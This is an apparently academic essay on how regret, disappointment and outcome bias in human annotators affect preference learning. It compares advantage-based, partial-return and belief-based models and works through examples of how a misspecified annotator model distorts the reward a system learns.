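People mostly regret their own decisions. Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people recalling regret felt more strongly that they should have known better, while those recalling disappointment felt more powerless. They also review research linking disappointment with events that somebody else caused.

Advantage-based regret comes closest to psychological regret in excluding luck. It counts only errors the agent could have avoided, and people draw the line between regret and disappointment in roughly the same place. But the annotator did not control the agent and only judges its behavior. If the agent's mistake causes the annotator any feeling, that feeling is probably closer to disappointment than to regret.

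### Three kinds of regret-sensitive annotator

Researchers who call an annotator "regret-sensitive" could mean that the person assesses the agent's errors, imagines living with the result, or fears having given the wrong label. These three kinds of annotator can respond quite differently to the same pair of clips, such as the drop into cell 6 and the walk to cell 4.

An annotator who is assessing errors picks the drop, because the hatch was the right decision and the robot that walked gave up 1 in expected return. The advantage-based model describes this annotator, who can judge the robots' decisions without emotion, like a chess coach marking a student's moves.

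Someone who imagines living with the result would rather be in cell 4 than in cell 6, so they pick the walk. If they instead imagine choosing before the hatch opens, the theories of anticipated regret and disappointment apply to them, including any curvature in φ or D. The wording of the labelling question can influence which reading people adopt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which asks for an assessment, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which invites people to imagine themselves where the path ends. Their neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", favours neither reading.

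For someone who fears giving the wrong label, the options are the labels and the possible results are approval and correction. Regret theory applies most literally to this person, because they are making a choice and will face its consequences. If they expect a supervisor to compare their answer with a colleague's, the safest label is the one they think the colleague will give, which may have little to do with the robot. They might also avoid answering. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe refusing and delaying decisions as two ways people protect themselves from regret, and a "can't tell" button makes refusing easy. Knox and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers from their analysis. If fear of error produced some of those answers, it removed difficult pairs from the data in a way that can't be detected from the remaining labels.

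### Opposite verdicts on the lopsided gambles

The two gambles used to introduce regret theory illustrate these differences. The likely small win (+1 with probability 0.9, otherwise −8) averages +0.1, and the long shot (+8 with probability 0.1, otherwise −1) averages −0.1. The table shows the action preferred under each model when the alternative is a sure 0, ignoring random errors.

| Model | Likely small win | Long shot |
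|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Gamble if it won, sure 0 if it lost | Gamble if it won, sure 0 if it lost |
| Change in expected return | Gamble if it won, sure 0 if it lost | Gamble if it won, sure 0 if it lost |
| Advantage-based regret | Gamble | Sure 0 |
| Regret theory, φ(x) = x\|x\| | Sure 0 | Gamble |
| Disappointment theory, D(x) = kx\|x\| with k above 0.017 | Sure 0 | Gamble |

Advantage-based regret and regret theory predict opposite preferences on both gambles, and the predicted preferences also differ in strength. Under advantage-based regret, the chance of choosing the gamble is 52.5% for the likely small win and 47.5% for the long shot. Putting regret theory's scores of −5.5 and +5.5 into the same logistic formula gives chances of 0.4% and 99.6%.

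The last two rows describe someone who chooses before the draw. An annotator who applies either theory to a finished clip prefers a gamble that won to a sure 0, and a sure 0 to a gamble that lost, because regret and disappointment only make the loss feel worse. On finished clips, both psychological theories therefore predict the same preferences as the change in expected return.

Over many clips, annotators who follow partial return or the change in expected return would favour the likely small win in 90% of pairs and the long shot in 10%. Those majorities match the advantage-based verdicts only by coincidence. If the likely small win lost 12 instead of 8, its expected utility would be −0.3 and the advantage-based verdict would switch to the sure 0, but 90% of the clips would still show a win.

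### Where the theories agree

All five models rank two actions in the same order if the actions start from the same state, have deterministic results and end the task. The luck term is then zero, disappointment is impossible, and any increasing φ ranks the more valuable action higher.

The agreement covers only the order. Under a linear φ, the logistic formula gives the better action a probability of 0.73 when the gap is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3. Under a squared φ, the probability at a gap of 3 rises to 0.9999. When results are certain, however, an analyst cannot measure the curvature of φ from such choices alone. If annotators almost never choose wrongly when the gap is 3, they may find large gaps disproportionately regrettable, or they may make fewer slips on obvious pairs than the logistic curve implies. Both explanations make the probability of a choice depend only on the size of the gap,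 so φs of different shapes can reproduce any pattern in the labels if paired with different error distributions.

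## What annotators respond to when they judge behaviour

When people judge someone else's decision after seeing how it turned out, luck usually affects their verdict. The advantage-based model implies instead that annotators ignore luck and compare each action with the best one available. Most of the evidence for this effect of luck comes from psychology studies in which people rated medical decisions and gambles, but two experiments in preference learning also support it.

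### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a series of short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He or his physician chose the operation, and he either recovered or died. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average across the cases, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it ended well. Many students remembered their rating of one version of a case and repeated it for the other, so the study probably understates the effect.

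Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. The two designs differ too much to compare these effect sizes closely, and the replication covers only one case, but it is strong evidence that the bias is real. Ratings of the same decision also varied almost twice as much after a failure as after a success.

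It is less clear that people consider this bias a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias anyway. In the replication, people rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they should take the outcome into account, and every group averaged above 4. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they too gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 versus 0.96). Many annotators may therefore consider outcomes on purpose.

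Annotators would sometimes be right to let the outcome affect their judgement. A result is legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew, which is why Baron and Hershey told participants the odds. Suppose that half of all robots choose an action that works 90% of the time, the other half choose one that works 50% of the time, and an annotator can't tell which action a clip shows. Seeing a success raises the probability that the robot chose the better action from 50% to 64%, while seeing a failure lowers it to 17%. An annotator who doesn't know the odds can therefore care only about decisions and still favour clips that end well.

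### What the rejected option would have paid

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to regret theory, because the judges also learned how the rejected option would have turned out. Forty people rated, from −30 to 30, how well someone had chosen between two prizes. Baron and Hershey told them that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew no more than they did. One choice was between a sure $100 and an even chance of $200, so both options were worth $100 on average. The last two columns of the table show how two preference models score each case if utility equals money.

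| Choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating | Optimal advantage | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Won $200 | 3.0 | 0 | +100 |
| Gamble | Won nothing | −8.9 | 0 | −100 |
| Sure $100 | Would have won nothing | 18.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure $100 | Would have won $200 | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |

People judged the decision to some extent. They rated taking the sure $100 higher than gambling and winning $200, perhaps because they thought the gamble wasn't worth the risk. But the result also mattered, as winning raised the gambler's rating by 11.9 points. The cautious person received $100 in either case, yet was rated 5.7 points higher when the gamble would have lost. Neither model in the table can explain that difference.

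Averaged over the experiment's four pairs of prizes, a gamble's result changed the rating by 9.9 points if the person had taken the gamble and by 5.0 points if they had rejected it. If judges give credit for the amount won, and further credit for doing better than the other option would have done, then the result of a gamble the person took affects both kinds of credit, while the result of one they rejected affects only the second. On this assumption, the comparison with the other option accounts for about half of the effect of winning or losing a gamble the person took.

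Loomes and Sugden's formula a + R(a − b) has the same two parts, so people seem to make regret theory's comparison on someone else's behalf. The judges may not have felt regret themselves, since they had chosen nothing and could lose nothing. Baron and Hershey considered another explanation, that a result draws attention to the arguments for or against a choice. Participants' ratings of those arguments gave this explanation some support for gambles the person had taken, but no significant support for gambles the person had rejected.

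Annotators seldom learn exactly what a rejected action would have led to, but if two clips start from the same state, each gives some idea of what the agent in the other passed up. Seeing two cases together may also make annotators give results more weight. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had participants evaluate someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Participants gave results more weight when they judged the two people together, although the researchers had expected joint evaluation to reduce outcome bias. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results reduced the bias.

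This matters for preference learning because annotators usually compare behaviours in pairs. But fair intentions are different from sound decisions, so the finding may not carry over. Doubts have also been raised about data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers document who collected their data, that she was not involved in collecting any data for these experiments.

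### A delivery task with chance

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added random tunnels to the delivery task, which let them use annotators' labels to test whether annotators judge decisions or outcomes. Entering either of the two tunnels on the left of the map was a good decision, because the van was far from its destination there and would probably come out closer. Entering either of the two on the right was a bad one.

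The ten people in every group each compared 50 pairs of segments. The table shows how often they chose the segment with the better score under each model. The control group answered the neutral question, and the other groups answered questions meant to encourage one model.

| Model | Neutral question | Question meant to encourage this model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
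| Advantage-based regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The change in expected return fitted the control group's choices slightly better, but the gap of 1.9 percentage points amounts to fewer than ten labels. The two models give identical scores to any segment in which the van stays out of the tunnels, so only some of the pairs could distinguish them. If a fifth of the pairs could, annotators agreed with the change in expected return on about 55% of those pairs, which could easily happen by chance.

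Asking about decision-making slightly reduced the regret model's average loss but also reduced the share of choices it predicted. Neither change was statistically significant. Asking which path people would prefer to start with unexpectedly brought answers closer to the regret model. However, this wording produced the lowest average loss under both models, so it may simply have made people answer more consistently.

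### How good a driver annotators imagine

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that annotators consider how well the particular agent is likely to behave, whereas the regret model assumes optimal behaviour. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the driver to make mistakes may prefer the longer road.

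Their belief-based preference model puts the following score for each action into the logistic formula:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the policy the annotator expects the agent to follow after training, and V^π and Q^π are the counterparts of V* and Q* under that policy. If the annotator expects optimal behaviour, this reduces to the ordinary regret model.

Suppose the long road is worth 0, while the cliff road is worth 10 if the car steers correctly and −10 if it goes over the edge. An optimal driver always steers correctly, so the regret model gives a probability of more than 0.9999 that the annotator prefers the cliff road. An annotator who expects correct steering only 40% of the time values the cliff road at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The belief-based model gives a probability of 0.12 that this annotator prefers the cliff road.

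To test whether such beliefs affect labels, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before labelling, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car followed the same path, but drove faster and with less room for error in one clip and more cautiously in the other. All the clips showed legal driving, so people could not just reject the one with an accident. The regret model predicts no difference between the groups, because the optimal advantage of a manoeuvre doesn't depend on how well the car drove in another video.

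After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers balanced the groups at 46 people each. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high reported confidence. People who had watched the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had watched the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that if we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would have the more cautious average about two times in three.

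The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from the crash group (p = 0.229) or the safe group (p = 0.847), so the study cannot show which video changed people's labels. It also does not show how good a driver annotators imagine when they have not been shown one, as is usual in preference learning.

The comparison is harder to interpret because it includes only confident answers. Dandekar and colleagues left out the rest because low confidence on online platforms often reflects inattention. But the videos may have changed which pairs people felt sure about, and if so, the two groups' averages cover different pairs.

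A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To check people's beliefs, the researchers asked which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. People who had watched the crashes expressed more concern. The videos therefore probably changed beliefs about the car, but we can't tell from these answers whether those beliefs caused the change in labels.

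Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return model also uses the annotator's expectations instead of optimal behaviour. It scores a segment by adding its partial return to the annotator's estimate of the reward still to come from the end state. They designed it to separate what annotators want from their beliefs about the environment.

The two models are closely related. If nothing happens by chance, the belief-based scores in a segment add up to

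partial return + V^π(end) − V^π(start)

If two segments start in the same state, V^π(start) cancels, so the models predict the same choices when transitions are deterministic and the annotator's estimate of future reward is V^π. The models differ when transitions are random, because only the bootstrapped return counts good or bad luck in where the agent ends up.

| Score | Includes luck? | What the annotator expects after the segment |
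|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not considered |
| Change in expected return | Yes | Optimal behaviour |
| Advantage-based regret | No | Optimal behaviour |
| Bootstrapped return | Yes | The annotator's own estimate |
| Belief-based | No | The behaviour they expect from the trained agent |

The driving study supports the idea that annotators' expectations matter, but it can't show which of the last two models describes annotators better. To compare the models, researchers would need to show annotators clips in which a good decision ends badly and vary the information they give them about the agent's skill.

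### Judging without a stake

Annotators do not usually bear the consequences of the behaviour they approve, which could weaken any regret or disappointment they anticipate. Studies of people choosing for others give some idea of how much this matters, although most measure attitudes to risk and loss. *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others* (2021) describes an early study that found no meaningful difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. Many later studies found that people were less risk-averse when choosing for someone else.

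*Economic Decisions for Others* (Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues, 2014) reports that 34 people were less loss-averse when making risky choices with a stranger's money than with their own. Mengarelli and colleagues suggest that regret involves a sense of responsibility that affects people's choices for themselves but not for others. Alternatively, participants may just have cared less about a stranger's losses.

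A 2015 study by Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström complicates both explanations. According to a summary by Lund University, people who decided for both themselves and others showed the same reduction in loss aversion as people who decided only for others. If people were less loss-averse only because they had nothing to lose or regret, those who also decided for themselves should have been more cautious.

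Annotators can care about what their labels do even when they have no personal stake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system. Some went against their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted it to follow.

Annotators seldom find out how a system trained on their labels behaves, and even if they did, they could hardly trace its behaviour to one label among thousands. Zeelenberg and colleagues expect the weight of anticipated regret to depend on how important a decision is and how much feedback a person expects. Both are usually low for a single label.

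The likely small win (+1 with probability 0.9, otherwise −8) illustrates how much feedback could matter. Suppose an annotator imagines choosing between this gamble and a sure 0 for someone else, cares about the result as much as if it were their own, and has φ(d) = d + d|d|. If they feel regret or rejoicing only when they learn both results, and the chance of learning them is f, the gamble's score is

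0.1 + f(0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 64) = 0.1 − 5.5f

The gamble scores −5.4 for someone who is sure to find out the result, so they refuse it. If the chance of finding out is only 1%, the score rises to about 0.05 and they accept, as expected utility theory recommends. People can also imagine results they never see, which would weaken this effect. Even so, experiments in which people gamble for themselves and see the results probably overstate how much anticipated regret affects annotators.

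The results annotators see in a clip influence them even if they get no later feedback. Baron and Hershey's judges had no stake in the gambles, but both the actual result and the missed one affected their ratings. Luck in the clips may therefore cause more error in the advantage-based model than annotators' fear of future regret.

Neither Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nor Dandekar and colleagues measured regret or disappointment in annotators, and neither varied whether annotators would learn the consequences of their labels. A direct test could adapt the 1996 feedback experiments by telling some annotators in advance that they will see how a robot trained on their labels performs and how it would have performed with the opposite labels. If annotators anticipate regret, those who are told this should choose differently from those who are not.

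## How a wrong model of regret distorts the learned objective

An analyst can fit the advantage-based model to labels from annotators who reward good luck, or who expect the agent to make mistakes, without seeing any sign that the model doesn't match them. Some mismatches between annotator and model don't harm the trained policy, but others train it to choose the worse action, and collecting more labels does not correct this.

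*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting the logistic model ranks options by their average win rate, which is an option's chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for every option, but nothing about why annotators choose as they do. An option that usually wins by a little can therefore rank above one that wins less often but by a lot.

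### A curved φ and the hedging chatbot

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question confidently or hedge. The annotator cannot check the facts and compares the two answers state by state, with φ(x) = x|x|.

| | Answer is right (0.9) | Answer is wrong (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the confident answer | 10 | −30 | 6 |
| Value of the hedged answer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| φ of the difference | 25 | −1,225 | −100 |

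The confident answer has an optimal advantage of 0 and the hedged one has −1, so the advantage-based model gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator picks the confident answer. But a regret score of −100 makes this annotator almost always pick the hedged one. An analyst who assumes the labels reflect advantage will fit a reward that scores hedging far above answering confidently. A chatbot trained on that reward will hedge, which lowers the true reward by an average of 1 per question.

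The same mistake affects every question where the chance of being right is between 87.5% and 98%. Answering confidently has the higher expected value above 87.5%, but this annotator prefers it only above 98%, so the chatbot learns to hedge in between. Squaring the differences exaggerates the effect, but any power above about 1.13 is enough to make the annotator prefer hedging when the chance of being right is 90%. The Rotterdam experiment that tailored options to each student found a power of 1.67, though students distorting the probabilities could explain that figure without any regret.

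Annotators who favour whichever option is more likely to win make the opposite mistake. They pick the confident answer even if a wrong one carries a loss of 100 and the expected value falls to −1.

An annotator's preference for hedged answers could have at least three explanations, all of which would produce the same labels. The annotator may have favoured the hedge because users would regret acting on a wrong answer. If so, the objective should include that regret, and the fitted reward is right to favour hedging. But the annotator may instead have focused on the worst case without feeling anything, or may have feared approving an answer that turned out to be false.

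### Cycles that look like noise

Among three options that each pay 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, an annotator with a squared φ prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with a score of 2/3 each time. If errors follow the logistic formula, each option wins about 66% of its comparisons with one rival and 34% with the other. All three average a 50% win rate, so the logistic model gives them equal scores.

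*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a closely related fit that removes the cycle. It finds the scores whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of each choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by the probability of choosing the other. Here the log-odds are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 2/3 for C over A. Score differences around a cycle always add up to zero, but these log-odds add up to 2, so no set of scores can reproduce all three. The closest fit gives every option a score of 0.

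Equal scores do no harm in this example because the options have the same expected value. But the analyst gets little sign that a cycle exists. Predicting 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.69, only slightly higher than the 0.64 from predicting the true probabilities, so the annotator just looks inconsistent.

The cycle distorts the fitted scores more when some pairs are missing from the data. If the annotator compares A with B and B with C, but never C with A, the fitted scores put A 2/3 above B and 4/3 above C. The model then predicts that the annotator would choose A over C 79% of the time, when the annotator prefers C 66% of the time. Leaving out a different pair would rank a different option first.

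Missing pairs can also make the learned reward higher for an inferior option. Adding 0.1 to every payoff of B makes its distribution better than A's, but the annotator still picks A over B 60% of the time. If the data contain only those two options, the learned reward is higher for A. If the data also include C and all pairs are equally common, B wins 56% of its comparisons on average, against 47% for each of the others, and the learned reward is correctly highest for B.

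### Lucky results and rare disasters

Suppose a gamble gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, and the alternative is a sure 0. The gamble's expected value and optimal advantage are both −9.1. Annotators who judge clips by their outcome and never err prefer the gamble when it gave +1 and the sure 0 when it gave −100, so they prefer the gamble in 90% of the comparisons.

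An analyst who assumes that these annotators judge by advantage has to give the gamble a single score, because an advantage depends only on the state and the action, not on what happened next. The logistic formula produces 0.9 when that score is log(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2. A policy trained on this score takes the gamble every time and loses 9.1 on average.

The fitted score does not depend on the size of the loss, so it would be +2.2 whether the loss were 10 or a million. Random errors reduce the score but do not correct its sign. If annotators err according to the logistic formula, they prefer a win of 1 to the sure 0 only 73% of the time, so they choose the gamble in 66% of all comparisons and its score is +0.65.

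Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the fitted function. The result of the gamble and the identity of the annotator are both hidden context. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help with university admissions, using feedback from students who mostly come from richer families. Most of these students prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who needed the grant.

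Luck and disagreement distort the reward in the same way, because the fit depends on how often an option wins, not on how much is at stake. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would avoid this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it recovers the expected utility, which is −9.1 for the gamble.

### Advantages used as rewards

The reverse mismatch can also occur, with annotators who judge by advantage and an analyst who assumes partial return. Both models add up one number per step, so the analyst can fit the partial-return model without difficulty. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the numbers the analyst calls rewards are then estimates of the optimal advantage.

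If the estimates are exact, the trained policy is still optimal under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. No action has a positive advantage, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total. A policy that always takes a best action collects 0, and one that takes any other action collects less.

Training can even be faster, because each step's reward immediately shows whether the action was good. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 grid tasks with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values by trial and error. The algorithm learned faster from a reward fitted to 100,000 advantage-based labels than from the true reward. They suggest this may be why the partial return model has worked so well in practice despite describing people's choices poorly.

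Estimates of the advantages are never exact, however, and comparisons of equally long segments leave their overall level undetermined. In the corridor with the exit in cell 0, the advantages are 0 for a step left and −2 for a step right. Adding 1.5 to both changes none of the predicted labels. A robot that takes the action with the higher number still walks to the exit. But a robot trained with these numbers as rewards gets 1.5 for a step left and −0.5 for a step right, so it gains 1 each time it steps left and back, and it never leaves.

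Knox and colleagues call any segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. If the best loop has a positive total, a policy trained on the fitted reward will avoid ending the task, because it can collect reward forever. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will end the task even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the fitted numbers in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. The results differed in only 75 runs, and the best loop's total correctly predicted the better method in 73 of them. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

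The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these tasks, but the grids had at most ten cells. Knox and colleagues have not worked out what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative in a given fit. They warn that the fit often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against ending a task.

Letting segments continue past the end of the task, with extra steps that earn 0, reduces the bias. In 30 grid tasks, this moved each state's highest estimate partway to 0. The analyst could also subtract each state's highest estimate from all the estimates in that state, which makes the maximum exactly 0. When the researchers did this in the 90 small grids, the two methods performed identically. They still advise against it because it could change the optimal policy if the annotators had judged by partial return. Neither correction helps if the exit moves, since even exact advantages depend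 on where it used to be.

### Wrong beliefs about the agent

Annotators who follow the belief-based model may be wrong about how well the agent will behave. In the driving example, the long road was worth 0, and the cliff road was worth 10 to a perfect driver but −2 to a car that steers correctly only 40% of the time. An annotator who expects this car to steer perfectly prefers the cliff road, and a policy that follows the label gets −2 instead of 0.

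Dandekar and colleagues bound such losses. They define the disagreement δ as the difference between the value an annotator assigns to an action and its value under the beliefs that would produce the best trained policy. For the cliff road, δ is 10 − (−2) = 12. If the annotator is wrong about one action in one state, the trained policy's expected return is at most δ/(1 − γ) below the best achievable, where γ is the discount factor.

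The reasoning assumes that the ideal beliefs are accurate. A wrong belief can then make the policy choose a worse action only if that action is worse by less than δ, so the loss from choosing it is at most δ. In the worst case, the agent loses δ at every step, for a discounted total of δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

The actual loss is often far below this worst case. With γ = 0.9, the bound for the car is 120, but the actual loss is 2. A refined bound also accounts for how often the agent visits the state. The car passes the fork once, at the start, so this bound is 12.

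The theorem also requires single-step segments, error-free labels, and a policy that fits every label and whose action in each state can be set independently. Neural networks do not meet the last condition, because training on one state also changes their outputs in others.

To study agents with limited abilities, Dandekar and colleagues simulated a robot on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The robot acted at random a fixed share of the time. A program labelled 100 random runs, imitating an annotator who assumed the robot acted at random a particular share of the time. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) then trained the robot on those labels. The table shows the average return.

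| Share the annotator assumed | Robot never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four robots. The exception was the robot that acted at random 10% of the time. It scored 3.11 when the annotator thought it never acted at random and 1.47 when the annotator knew that it did.

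Dandekar and colleagues conclude that assuming optimal behaviour becomes a hindrance as the robot gets less reliable, because the robot learns to walk too close to the cliffs. But the assumption did less harm in their results than this suggests. Compared with accurate beliefs, it lowered returns by 0.4 for the robot with 30% random actions and by 1.1 for the one with 50%, whereas underestimating the perfect robot lowered them by 4.4 to 6.2. Returns also did not fall steadily as beliefs became less accurate. Assuming 10% random actions gave lower returns than assuming none for every robot, including the one that did act randomly 10% of the time. Assuming optimal behaviour might do much more harm in a task where a single mistake is a catastrophe.

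### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which modeling errors are tolerable when learning from demonstrations, where the data show how often a person takes each action. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, resembles the logistic model. It assumes that a person takes an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where β measures how consistent they are. Skalse and Abate proved that if the person takes every action at least occasionally, fitting this model recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the optimal actions are the person's most frequent ones. Biases that only change how often a person makes each mistake are therefore harmless for finding the best policy.

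Ranking all the other policies correctly is much harder. The analyst can still do it with the wrong β, but not with any other error. If the model assumes the person always acts optimally, no error is tolerable.

A wrong model of annotators does more harm when learning from comparisons than from demonstrations. Suppose annotators choose the best of three answers over either of the others 51% of the time, and the second-best over the worst 99% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the logistic model ranks the second-best answer first because its average win rate is 74%, compared with 51% for the best answer and 25% for the worst.

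This cannot happen if the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the options' values and rises with it. A better answer then beats any given rival more often than a worse one does, so it has a higher average win rate. A curved φ satisfies this condition when outcomes are certain. If three answers are certain to be worth 0, 1 and 3, a squared φ turns their differences of 1, 2 and 3 into log-odds of 1, 4 and 9, and the scores that fit these with the least squared error are 0, 2.3 and 7.7. The scores are in the right order, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer still picks the best one.

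However, the distances between the scores are wrong, which matters if the policy later faces uncertain outcomes. A gamble with a 32% chance of the best answer and a 68% chance of the worst has an expected value of 0.96, slightly less than the middle answer's 1. Under the fitted scores, the gamble is worth 2.45 and the middle answer 2.33, so the policy chooses the gamble.

One can correct the distances without knowing the curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that some increasing function turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. If the answers vary enough, this requirement determines the rewards apart from their scale and overall level. A limit on how far the trained model may move from its reference model then fixes how strongly the rewards affect it.

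This result applies to curvature when outcomes are certain, but not to any of the first three illustrations. In those, annotators almost never chose the confident answer although it was worth 1 more, chose one of two equally valuable options 66% of the time, and chose a gamble worth 9.1 less 90% of the time. No increasing function of the difference in expected value could produce those choices.

### How far small errors can spread

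An analyst may choose the right kind of model but get one of its settings slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. The same is true of errors about where actions lead.

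The proof uses rewards that cannot be inferred from behaviour. Suppose we assign a number to every state, subtract that number from the agent's reward when it leaves the state, and add γ times the number when it enters. These changes cancel over time, so the agent behaves as before, but only if its discount factor is exactly γ. If a state's number is a million and two discount factors differ by 0.001, the agent is left with a reward or penalty of 1,000 for entering that state, which could outweigh everything else in the task.

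Optimal advantages are unaffected by these changes to the reward, so the regret model has the same weakness. An analyst who trains a policy in the original task with the same wrong discount factor may never notice the mistake, because the two errors cancel. The mistake matters when someone uses the reward with a different discount factor or in a new environment.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that when a person undervalues later rewards, the average error in the model of that person is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. Under their smoothness condition, this also limits the error in the learned reward. But the constant of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is a KL divergence of 9.1. A model with that much error could give a person's typical action a probability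 9,000 times too low.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward shrank, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the reward.

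These conclusions differ partly because the two teams measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that multiplying a reward by 100 makes this difference huge without changing which policy is best. They add that two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by this measure but lead to opposite behaviour.

The number of unknowns probably matters more. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the analyst had to infer one number, such as the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. With a single unknown, the fit cannot include a hidden reward of a million. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every transition, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could rule out the worst cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed. A chatbot's reward model has an enormous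 number of adjustable parameters, which makes the pessimistic results harder to dismiss. However, both teams studied demonstrations rather than comparisons between answers.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and others showing that being wrong about a person's options is also sometimes catastrophic. This is a particular concern for regret, because annotators may be comparing a clip with an alternative that neither clip shows.

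To separate the shape of an annotator's regret from their values, an analyst needs assumptions or evidence beyond the labels. Skalse and Abate describe an obstacle to learning both from the labels alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann identified in 2018. If an algorithm looks for the simplest combination of a reward and a model of the person, the candidates will always include some useless combinations. For example, it could treat the person as perfectly rational and every slip as something they wanted.

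## Modelling regret-sensitive annotators or changing the task

If annotators do not follow the advantage-based model, an analyst can fit a model that describes them better, or change the labelling task so that their choices come closer to the simpler model.

### Estimating φ from choices

Labels on outcomes that are certain cannot reveal the curvature of φ, because a different assumption about annotators' errors can always explain the same labels. Labels on uncertain outcomes can reveal it if annotators see what each option would give in each state. If annotators are equally likely to err in either direction, they split evenly between two options when the regret scores are equal, however large their errors tend to be. An even split between certain outcomes shows only that they are equally good, since φ(0) is 0 for every φ, but an even split between uncertain ones can show how a small difference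 between the options in one state weighs against a large difference in another.

In the hedging example, the chatbot's confident answer was 5 better than the hedged one if it was right and 35 worse if it was wrong. An analyst could show annotators both cases and vary the stated probability p that the answer is right. Annotators split evenly when

pφ(5) = (1 − p)φ(35)

If φ is linear, this happens at 87.5%. If they split at 95% instead, φ(35) is 19 times φ(5) rather than 7 times, so φ raises gaps to a power of about 1.5.

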